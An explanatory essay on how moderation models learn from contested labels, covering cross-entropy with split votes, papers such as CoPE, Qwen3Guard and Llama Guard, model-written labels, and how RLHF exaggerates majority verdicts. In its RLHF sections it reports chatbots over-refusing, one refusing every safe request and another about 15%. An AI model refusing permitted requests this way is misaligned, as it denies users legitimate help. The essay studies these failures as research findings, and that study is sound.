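Developers usually teach a moderator model a platform's decisions by instruction tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. When labellers disagree about a post, what the model learns depends on how the developers turned the votes into labels.

### What one example teaches

The invented wedding post could become this training example.

| Part | Text |
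|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the post breaks the policy. Answer "violation" or "no violation". |
| Policy | Remove attacks on people for their nationality, ethnicity or religion. Allow posts that report or condemn such attacks. |
| Post | "Lovely wedding. The groom's lot are Ruritanian, so guess who paid for the bar." |
| Desired answer | violation |

The model reads the first three parts and gives each possible answer a probability. If "violation" gets probability p and "no violation" gets the rest, 1 − p, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p when the stored answer is "violation" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "no violation". A model that gives the stored answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Each training step changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

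Now suppose that the training set contains many posts that the model can't tell apart, and that a share q of them have the label "violation". The average loss on these posts is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its slope is

dL/dp = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p).

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability p equals the label frequency q, because the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. If 60% of the labels are "violation", the average loss is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 1.23 at p = 0.95. Overconfidence raises the average because the model incurs a large loss on the 40% of posts with the other label.

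This is why a model trained on individual votes can learn that people split 60–40. A soft label of 0.6 has the same effect because it weights the two penalties by 0.6 and 0.4. A model trained on majority labels learns to be more certain than the votes justify, and larger panels widen the gap. With panels of 101, the loss is lowest when the model predicts about 0.98, which is the correct probability that most of the panel will object but overstates the share of people who would.

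This averaging works only if the model treats similar posts alike. A large model that sees the same examples several times can memorise each label instead. If a post has the hard label "violation", the loss on that post is lowest when the model assigns "violation" a probability of 1, even if half the annotators disagreed. Memorising a soft label does less harm because the model learns the recorded vote share.

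### From labels to written policies

Early attempts at tuning language models for moderation ran into this memorisation problem. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation* (2023), Ma, Zhang and colleagues tuned two Chinese chat models on 7,200 posts in six categories, including gambling, violence and harmless content. When they trained the larger model on labels alone and tested it on English hate-speech data from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, it put every post in the same category.

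They then asked GPT-4 to analyse each training post and reach a verdict without seeing the human label. They discarded the analyses that led to a wrong verdict and trained the smaller model on the rest. Its F1 on Chinese test posts rose from 0.45 to 0.76, above GPT-4's 0.72. The tuned model did almost as well, at 0.74, when it gave its verdict without writing an analysis first, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning in the training data. *GuardReasoner* (2025) later presented a moderator model that writes its reasoning with each verdict.

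Filtering examples this way likely makes the model less reliable on borderline content. The posts on which GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed probably include many that people would also disagree about, and the filter removes them from training.

Meta's Llama Guard, also from 2023, is a Llama language model tuned to check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories of harm involved. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a third version built on Llama 3.1 and a fourth, with 12 billion parameters, that also reads images. Developers can put their own guidelines in the prompt, but Llama Guard often applies them badly. In *STAND-Guard*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured an average F1 of 0.34 on 38 English yes-or-no tasks with written guidelines. Majumdar and colleagues also found it weak on Bluesky posts.

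Wang and colleagues at Microsoft tried to make a small model, Mistral-7B, more adaptable by tuning it on 19 moderation tasks at once, each with its own guideline. On new posts from those tasks, its average F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.68, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading general model. On 38 tasks it had not been trained on, its average F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.58, close to GPT-4-Turbo's 0.59.

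The gains on unfamiliar tasks were uneven. F1 fell on seven of the 38 tasks, including one based on Reddit's rules, where it went from 0.16 to 0.13. Training on several guidelines doesn't force a model to use their details. If every guideline about hate speech forbids roughly the same posts, the model can reach a low loss by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

### Training on policies that contradict each other

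In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) designed their training data to make that shortcut fail by pairing the same post with several policies that require different answers. Their model, also called CoPE, is a version of Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. It reads a policy and a post and answers 0 or 1.

One policy might forbid all demeaning stereotypes about nationalities, and another only threats of violence. The wedding joke breaks only the first. If half the policies in the training set forbid the joke and half allow it, a model that ignores the policy can do no better than predict p = 0.5, with an average loss of 0.69, while one that uses the policy can bring the loss close to zero.

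The researchers covered seven areas, including hate speech, harassment, self-harm and drug sales. For each area they wrote a moderate policy and four variants, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they then made three to five versions of each policy by removing definitions or subcategories, such as one of the protected groups. Each of these areas had roughly 15 to 25 policies, all applied to the same posts.

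Contradictory labels are useful only if the policies explain the contradictions, so the researchers needed policies with very little room for interpretation. They drafted a policy and had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, reword it without changing the meaning. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 then labelled the same posts under both wordings. Human reviewers checked the posts whose labels differed, corrected the labels and revised the policy. The researchers repeated this process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. In a final round, human reviewers settled the remaining disputes.

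On policies and posts held out from training, CoPE had an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech, against 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024. For toxicity, the scores were 0.90 and 0.75, and for self-harm both models scored 0.88. CoPE scored lowest on harassment, at 0.73, but GPT-4o scored only 0.30 there because it missed 83% of the violations. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset from other researchers, the two models tied at 0.84.

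These results show that a small model can apply policies with unfamiliar wording and levels of strictness within areas it has trained on. They are weaker evidence that contradictory training examples are the reason, because the held-out policies were produced the same way as the training policies, and the experiments do not compare CoPE with a copy trained without the contradictions.

CoPE also avoids much of what makes split-vote posts difficult by excluding questions about a writer's intentions or the truth of a claim from its policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that the method requires policies on which human raters can agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, and that highly subjective categories may fall short. However, their test of clarity mostly compared one AI labelling with another, and GPT-4 could assign the same labels under two wordings while people still disagreed about both.

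CoPE lets a platform address part of the problem of borderline content by writing rules for it. If a policy says that jokes about a nation being stingy are violations, the model can learn to follow it even if many users object, but somebody still has to decide what the policy should say.

### A third label for contested content

Other developers have kept the disputed cases and given them their own label. The dataset behind NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard has a category called "needs caution". *ExpGuard* (2026) explains that one version of Aegis-Guard counts this content as unsafe, to catch as much harm as possible, and another counts it as safe, to avoid blocking too much.

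The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a family of moderator models that classify content as "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The third label is for content whose harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. A platform can use the same model in strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

The team had more than 1.19 million training examples, but few were labelled controversial. They created most of the controversial labels by using the fact that a model trained on a larger share of safe examples passes some borderline content it would otherwise flag.

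The team split the training data into two halves. On the first half, they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one stricter than the other. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked any example on which the models disagreed as "controversial". They repeated the process with the halves reversed, then used a larger Qwen model to correct labelling errors. The team's report is inconsistent about which mixture produced the stricter model, but the procedure requires only that the two models differ.

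A "controversial" label of this kind marks content that two models classify differently. It therefore measures model uncertainty, which need not match disagreement among people. If both models classified the wedding joke as safe, it would keep the label "safe" even if people disagreed about it.

The extra label helps a model fit different policies. The team compared two versions of a four-billion-parameter model, one trained with the label and one without. These are the F1 scores on three sets of prompts.

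| Test set | Two labels only | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.711 | 0.662 | 0.809 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.702 | 0.679 | 0.802 |
| Aegis | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.753 |

The Qwen team's model does better in loose mode on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation because their labels are permissive, while Aegis has strict labels. Much of the apparent error on a moderation benchmark may therefore reflect a difference between the benchmark's policy and the model's. The Qwen team's headline averages use the better mode for each test set, which makes the model look stronger than it would in any single mode. A platform could choose a mode by testing both on its own labelled posts.

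A platform could also move the threshold of an ordinary two-label model, which the comparison tests at only one setting. But a cost-based threshold requires calibrated probabilities, and *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that there is no clear evidence that moderator models produce them.

*GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct claim, that diverse, representative data improve safety and robustness on "complex, borderline cases". Machlovi and colleagues built a collection with 106 categories from existing datasets on hate speech, bias, emotion and attempts to trick chatbots, then tuned Google's Gemma 3 on it to make GemmaGuard. On prompts, GemmaGuard had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation system and 0.61 for Llama Guard.

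Those figures do not establish the claim about borderline cases. They combine easy and hard examples, and GemmaGuard, unlike its competitors, had trained on data labelled to the same scheme as the test. Machlovi and colleagues mapped the older datasets' labels onto common categories and collected no new human annotations. GemmaGuard's higher score may therefore mean that it learned how those datasets' annotators separated harmful posts from acceptable ones. Testing the claim would require separate results for posts on which the annotators disagreed.

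Datasets for moderator models may contain few borderline posts. When two people checked 128 examples from GuardSet, the dataset in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, one agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127. Agreement that high would be very surprising on posts like the wedding joke.

General models have caught up with many specialised ones. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests moderators on several kinds of media, and two of its three best performers were general models with no special tuning for moderation. Its results also show that judging moderators by how much harm they catch can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general model, scored 80.3 for safety but only 11.7 on a test of over-sensitivity, because it flagged a large share of harmless content.

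### Tuning on tweets that split their annotators

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models classify split-vote posts. It used the 10,753 tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, each with five votes on whether it was offensive. Twelve models were given a definition of offensive language and asked for a yes or no. The last row of the table is calculated from the number of tweets with each label.

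| Average accuracy | Votes 5–0 | Votes 4–1 | Votes 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six closed models | 88.3% | 71.9% | 57.4% |
| Six open models | 86.1% | 69.2% | 56.4% |
| Always answering "not offensive" | 80.9% | 64.7% | 54.6% |

On the 3–2 tweets, the closed models were less than three percentage points better than a program that never flagged anything. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters beat the eight-billion version by only 2.8 points on these tweets, compared with 5.8 points on unanimous tweets.

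The models also leaned towards flagging. On tweets that annotators had called inoffensive by 3–2, accuracy was only 46%. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. Its definition of offensiveness included profanity and sarcastic humour, so a model that applied it literally would flag friendly swearing. One tweet that split the annotators, for example, used a swear word to express enthusiasm for Black Lives Matter.

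An accuracy of 57% is better than it first appears, because even a model that knew the majority opinion about every tweet would not match every 3–2 vote. If the true vote shares of all tweets were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, such a model would match only 66% of the 3–2 votes. That figure is a rough guide, since the tweets in this dataset are probably not spread so evenly.

The models' confidence is a clearer failing, since a good moderator could recognise that annotators were split without guessing which view was in the majority. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times per tweet, with different amounts of randomness in its output, and took the share of "offensive" answers as its confidence. They measured the average squared difference between this share and the share of annotators who had said "offensive".

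When annotators split 3–2 on a tweet, the share choosing a given label is either 0.4 or 0.6. A model that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.01 on these tweets. A model that gave the same answer in all five runs on each tweet, and matched the majority 60% of the time, would have an error of 0.24. GPT-4o, the most accurate model overall, had an error of 0.19, so its verdicts were much closer to complete certainty than to the annotators' near-even split.

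Agreement between runs of the same model stayed above a kappa of 0.75 even on 3–2 tweets. Different models agreed much less with each other, with a kappa of only 0.28 between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Agreement between repeated runs is a rough measure of a model's confidence, and the researchers did not examine the probabilities the models assigned to each answer.

#### Examples in the prompt

The simplest way to teach a model about contested posts is to put a few in the prompt. Lu and colleagues did this with pairs of tweets, one offensive and one not, chosen at different levels of annotator agreement. GPT-4o did best with two pairs, which raised its accuracy from 93.1% to as much as 95.7% on test tweets where annotators were unanimous, from 79.8% to 86.1% where they split 4–1, and from 60.9% to 63.9% where they split 3–2.

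But every combination of examples slightly increased GPT-4o's squared error on 3–2 tweets, so its confidence matched the votes less closely even though its answers became more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B, which started from lower accuracy, improved on both measures. With a single pair of 3–2 tweets in the prompt, its accuracy on such tweets rose from 57.1% to 64.1%, and its squared error fell from 0.24 to 0.18.

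#### Training on contested tweets

The researchers then instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. They drew 1,800 tweets from each level of agreement and gave the model the majority label as the desired answer. Each row below is for a different training set.

| Training tweets | Accuracy, 5–0 | Accuracy, 4–1 | Accuracy, 3–2 | Squared error, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 66.5% | 54.1% | 0.229 |
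| 5–0 only | 89.0% | 73.6% | 58.2% | 0.237 |
| 4–1 only | 90.4% | 74.8% | 59.7% | 0.229 |
| 3–2 only | 86.5% | 70.7% | 56.3% | 0.167 |
| All three levels | 96.0% | 85.8% | 64.4% | 0.215 |

Training on 3–2 tweets alone improved accuracy the least and calibration the most, as the derivation predicts. Similar tweets in that set often had opposite labels, so the loss was lowest at a probability near the middle, and the model's answers varied more between runs. The unanimous tweets had little such conflict, and training on them made calibration slightly worse.

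This effect on confidence was much weaker in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. When Lu and colleagues trained it on 3–2 tweets alone, its squared error on such tweets fell only from 0.238 to 0.224. It is therefore too early to recommend using hard labels on contested posts to teach uncertainty. Soft labels would supply the vote shares directly.

Both models did best after training on all three levels. On 3–2 tweets, Llama predicted the majority label 64.4% of the time and Qwen 65.4%, close to the rough limit of 66%. Their confidence remained far from the votes, with squared errors of about 0.22, so instruction tuning had not taught them that these tweets were contested.

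Lu and colleagues conclude that including tweets with disagreement improves training, but their combined set had 5,400 tweets and each single-level set only 1,800, so the improvement may partly reflect the larger set. Results were mixed when the sets were equal in size, at 3,600 tweets each. Llama's overall accuracy was higher after training on 4–1 and 3–2 tweets than on 5–0 and 4–1 tweets (82.5% against 80.3%), while Qwen's was lower (81.9% against 82.3%). Contested posts seem worth keeping in a large training set, but there is no consistent evidence that training on them improves accuracy more than training on clear ones.

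The Llama models trained on single levels of agreement also transferred poorly to another dataset, the Implicit Hate Corpus. Their accuracy on it was 58.9% before training and at most 59.4% afterwards. Most of the gain on the tweets may therefore have come from learning how this group of annotators used the word "offensive".

Missing context probably accounts for some of the remaining errors. An earlier review of 2,570 tweets on which annotators had disagreed found labelling errors in only 12, but classed 334 as lacking context. Four of the untuned models also did worse on sarcasm, with an F1 of 0.55 on sarcastic tweets compared with 0.84 on tweets with swearing.

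All twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The difficulty seems to persist, though, since none of the newer models Omar and colleagues tested passed on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

### When another model writes the labels

Language models now label most of the training data for these moderators. GPT-4 labelled most of CoPE's examples, and a vote among several Qwen models supplied preliminary labels for Qwen3Guard. Such labels are cheap and consistent, but consistency may be a drawback if people disagree about the right label.

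*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-written labels on German TikTok comments from the accounts of six major political parties. The task was to identify hostility towards immigrants without flagging criticism of immigration policy. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used 1,200 with several votes each for development and testing, and the other 3,800, with one vote each, for training.

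They trained four small text classifiers, which learn from labels without reading a policy. With 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2, the classifiers did about as well as with the 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. With nearly 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four beat the versions trained on human labels. The best had a macro-F1 of 0.77, up from 0.73, while the fourth fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the human labels.

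The test might have favoured GPT-5.2 by rewarding agreement with the majority, so Hakimi and colleagues repeated it with soft labels estimated from the individual votes. The same three classifiers did better again. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to people, because each human training label was one person's opinion and pairs of crowdworkers agreed with a kappa of only 0.47. Collecting three votes per comment would have produced better labels but cost three times as much.

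GPT-5.2 also worked much better when the researchers split the task into two questions, first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With a single question, the model tended to flag any comment that combined immigration with a negative tone. On comments about welfare and economic competition, its flagging rate was 28.7 percentage points higher than the human annotators' rate. Using two questions reduced the gap to 0.7 points. The annotators had also needed two questions, as their agreement in a single-question pilot was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175).

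Splitting the question did not fix the labels for comments about border control, where every version of the model labels exceeded the human rate by at least 45 points. A platform that trained its moderator on those labels would teach it to treat a political opinion as hostility, and collecting more labels from the same source would reinforce the mistake.

The classifiers trained on model-written labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Among those trained on human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.9. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open model.

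The cross-entropy derivation offers a possible explanation. Six people with different standards will often give similar comments conflicting labels, which pulls the classifier's probability towards the middle. A single language model is more likely to label them all the same way, which pulls the probability towards 0 or 1. This is a conjecture. The researchers used focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right, and a classifier trained this way need not output probabilities equal to the label frequencies.

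Training on human labels did not always prevent confident errors. One comment said that "we take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by "Leitkultur", a German term for a dominant culture to which immigrants should adapt. A sarcastic emoji made it unclear whether the writer was mocking tolerance or the demand for assimilation. Three classifiers, trained separately on labels from people, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, all chose the reading that most annotators had rejected, with confidences of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.92 respectively. A system that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would have decided this one without them.

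## RLHF and contested judgements

When developers tune a moderator on individual votes, its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the split among voters. RLHF also starts from people's choices, but it then trains the model to produce whichever answers score best. Depending on the settings, the model can end up putting nearly all its probability on one answer even where people split 60–40.

### From comparisons to a trained model

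RLHF usually begins with an instruction-tuned model, called the reference model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which this model generates the answers that people compare. For a moderator, the prompt could be a policy and the wedding post, and the answers could be "violation" and "no violation".

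The reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice a person made. This is the cross-entropy loss from instruction tuning, applied to choices between answers.

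Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained only to maximise the score can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The model is trained to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

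### A 60–40 split, step by step

Suppose 60% of people prefer the verdict "violation" for the wedding post. The reward model fits their choices best when the gap d between the scores satisfies 1 / (1 + e^−d) = 0.6, which gives

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.41.

Let s be the probability that the reference model gives to "violation", and p the probability after training. Only the gap between scores matters, so we can score "no violation" as 0 and "violation" as d. Training then maximises

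J(p) = pd − β [p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))].

The slope is zero when

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(s/(1 − s)) + d/β,

or, in terms of odds,

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × 1.5^(1/β).

If the reference model is neutral (s = 0.5) and β is 1, the odds are 1.5 and the trained model answers "violation" 60% of the time, as people did. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model answers "violation" 98% of the time. With no penalty, it would always choose the majority verdict, even if people had split 51–49.

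The table gives the trained model's probability of "violation" for other starting points. In every case, 60% of people prefer that verdict.

| Reference model's probability of "violation" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 11% | 75% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | over 99% |

A heavy penalty for departing from the reference model preserves the vote share only if that model was neutral. Otherwise, it mostly preserves the model's own leaning. A light penalty can overcome that leaning, but it exaggerates the majority.

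A model that chooses the majority verdict nearly every time agrees with people often, but this distorts the probability that platforms need for setting thresholds. If 45% of people would remove a post, and a platform treats this share as the probability of violation, the platform should remove the post under the earlier threshold of 0.17. After RLHF with a neutral start and β = 0.1, the model's probability is only 0.12, so the post stays up.

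### How far the example carries over

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the 60–40 split exactly and that training reaches the best possible result. In practice, developers often stop training early, which leaves the model closer to where it started. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the training target is itself distorted.

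A reference model is also unlikely to be neutral in practice. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since the probability of a text falls with each added word. Length differences would therefore affect moderators that write out their reasoning, but not those that give one-word verdicts.

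The weight of the penalty also varies between projects. Xiao and colleagues tested weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, while Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, used 0.02 to train chatbots. At 0.02, the formula turns a 51–49 split into 88–12 if the model starts out neutral. The PKU-SafeRLHF training also included other terms that restrained the model, so the formula is only a rough guide to what happened.

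The mix of training data can matter more than any of this. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a chatbot on comparisons of which only about 1% concerned safety. The first version refused every safe request in their evaluation. Too few of the comparisons on safe requests had included a refusal as the worse answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful replies. Nobody had voted for this behaviour, and no formula for a single comparison would have predicted it. The researchers had to add examples of bad refusals to the data and train again.

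Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. In the two-verdict case, the best p is then exactly 0.6, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. The simplest version allowed meaningless text, so they applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model. In tests on chatbot data, this reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for a smaller model.

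A moderation model that reproduces the split by picking its verdict at random, with a 60% chance of "violation", would sometimes remove one user's joke and leave up an identical one. To treat identical jokes the same way, the platform would have to apply a fixed threshold to the model's probability instead.

### What pooled preferences hide

Even an accurate vote share leaves out who voted and how much they cared. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its hypothetical example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. The majority gains slightly,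 while poorer students may miss the information they need to afford college.

A moderator could make the same mistake. Suppose 30 of every 100 users are Ruritanian and the wedding joke causes each of them 10 units of distress, while removing it deprives each of the other 70 of one unit of amusement. Leaving the joke up makes users worse off by 300 units in total, and removing it by 70. But the comparisons record only that 70% of users would keep it, so the reward model gives "no violation" the higher score.

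Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving weight to how strongly people feel is also risky, because a small group with extreme views could then decide the outcome. They also prove that, in general, developers cannot recover average strength of feeling from comparisons alone, however many they collect.

Their main result is that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. The result assumes plenty of data in which people compare every pair of options equally often. The Borda count always follows the majority when there are two verdicts, but not always when there are three.

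Suppose the platform can also leave a post up behind a warning. Sixty per cent of people would rank leaving the post up as it is first, adding a warning second and removing it third. The other 40% would rank adding a warning first, removing the post second and leaving it up as it is third.

| Option | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
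| Leave up | 60% (over warning) | 60% (over removal) | 60% |
| Add warning | 40% (over leaving up) | 100% (over removal) | 70% |
| Remove | 40% (over leaving up) | 0% (over warning) | 20% |

The reward model would favour the warning, although 60% of people prefer to leave the post alone. That might be a reasonable compromise, but the developers would have adopted it without deciding to. The result is also open to manipulation, because leaving the post alone would win if everyone in the majority pretended to like the warning least.

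Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two answers, while others had chosen the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets together has no information about which criterion an annotator used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, this model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness choices. However, the harmlessness model was only about 50% accurate at judging helpfulness, no better than chance.

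The researchers' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. An answer that some people like and others strongly dislike should get a wide range. They also calculated how much of the variation in scores the text could explain. For one version of the model, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without being given that information. Ranking answers by the low end of their ranges cut the rate of harmful choices from 25% to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

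Pooling crowdworkers' reactions to posts with trained moderators' readings of the policy would create a similar mixture.

### How often labellers agree

Disagreement is common in RLHF data. Xiao and colleagues cite two influential projects from 2022 with disagreement rates of 23% and 37%, either among labellers or between labellers and researchers. If every comparison divided people to the same degree, a 37% disagreement rate would correspond to a split of about 75–25.

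Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone's preferences were weak. Agreement, measured by kappa weighted by the size of each disagreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement.

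Most of the disagreements between annotators had little to do with harm. In a sample from MultiPref, length contributed to 38% of them and ambiguity in the request to 20%. Another 20% involved two refusals that differed in how they refused. If a moderator model explains its verdicts, annotators' choices could also depend on how long or polite the explanations are, and the reward model would learn those preferences along with the annotators' views of the policy.

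Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement. A model trained on every vote should in theory learn a smaller gap in scores for a divided pair than for a unanimous one, but the gaps were similar. The researchers also measured how often the size of the gap correctly ranked a random strongly divided pair as more contentious than a random agreed pair. Guessing would score 0.50. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and training on every vote instead of the majority choice did not help.

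The 60–40 example may therefore make RLHF look better than it is. A reward model is trained on most pairs of answers only once, with a few votes, so it has to estimate how people would split by using other pairs that may be only loosely similar. If it scores the preferred verdict as far ahead in a contested case as in an uncontested one, the information about the split is lost before reinforcement learning begins.

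Models that predicted a range of scores did better at recognising divided pairs. The best scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting people's choices. These scores are modest and the data came from chatbot conversations, so the results only weakly support using such a model to find posts that need human review.

### Separate questions for helpfulness and harm

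Asking narrower questions can reduce hidden context. For the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, Ji and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. A detailed explanation of how to bribe an official could then be judged both the more helpful answer and the more harmful one. Annotators also labelled each answer safe or unsafe and gave the unsafe ones a severity level.

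The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness choices and a "cost model" on the harm judgements. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the helpfulness score while trying to keep the cost model's score within a limit. They compared the resulting chatbots with ones trained on a single overall preference, measuring how often each beat its own starting model.

| Starting model | Overall preference: helpfulness | Separate judgements: helpfulness | Overall preference: harmlessness | Separate judgements: harmlessness |
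|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgements did better in every comparison, though only slightly on harmlessness for Alpaca 1. The training algorithm changed along with the labels, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from separating the judgements.

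The safe and unsafe labels are especially relevant to moderation because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score leaves every preference unchanged, so the scores can rank two answers but can't show whether either is acceptable. In one example from the dataset, both answers explained how to break into a government database. Annotators judged one less harmful but labelled both unsafe. A moderator trained only on the comparison would learn which answer was less harmful, but not that both were unsafe. The cost model avoids this by using the labels to fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

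Agreement in this project was high, with crowdworkers matching the quality-control team 85% of the time and agreement between all pairs of groups ranging from 82% to 88%. But annotators saw a label and explanation suggested by GPT-4 before deciding on each answer. The project also returned batches for relabelling if too many labels failed inspection. Both measures probably improved consistency, but they could also have hidden disagreements that people would have expressed on their own.

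### Written rules as a reply to inconsistent labellers

Mu and colleagues ran into inconsistent labelling at OpenAI. When comparing replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some annotators preferred replies that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US. Fixing such problems in human data may mean writing new instructions and collecting the comparisons again.

Their alternative, rule-based rewards, breaks the desired behaviour into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness alone:

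total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ is the probability of the first statement and w₁ its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated replies of known quality. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these included an ideal refusal, flawed refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. The researchers then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the replies correctly. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the prompts for the grading model.

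In a blind evaluation, members of the research team compared this method with training on human safety comparisons, using the corrected data.

| Training | Replies free of forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The chatbot trained on human comparisons was the safest, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. Training with rule-based rewards made the chatbot slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals. The annotators who made the comparisons knew the policy and had been doing similar work for months, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the over-caution.

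The method works best when the statements are easy to check. Most people can agree on whether a reply contains an apology, but they would still disagree on whether the statement "the post demeans a nationality" is true of the wedding joke. Mu and colleagues also assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a detailed policy, and they acknowledge that subjective tasks are harder to turn into rules. Even in their experiment, human labellers agreed with only 85% of the automatic decisions that a request was safe to answer.

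### Refusing well and judging well

All these experiments trained chatbots to give better replies, which is a different task from judging what other people write. A request to classify a hateful post is legitimate, and the policy in the OpenAI experiment required the chatbot to comply. A model could reliably refuse to write hate speech and still misjudge a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

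Safety training could affect moderation in several ways. A model might refuse to give a verdict because the post contains a slur. It might give verdicts but flag harmless posts because it learned to treat certain words as signs of harm. Or practice at recognising harmful requests might make it a better judge. Researchers could distinguish these effects by giving the same policies and posts to a base model, its instruction-tuned version and its RLHF version.

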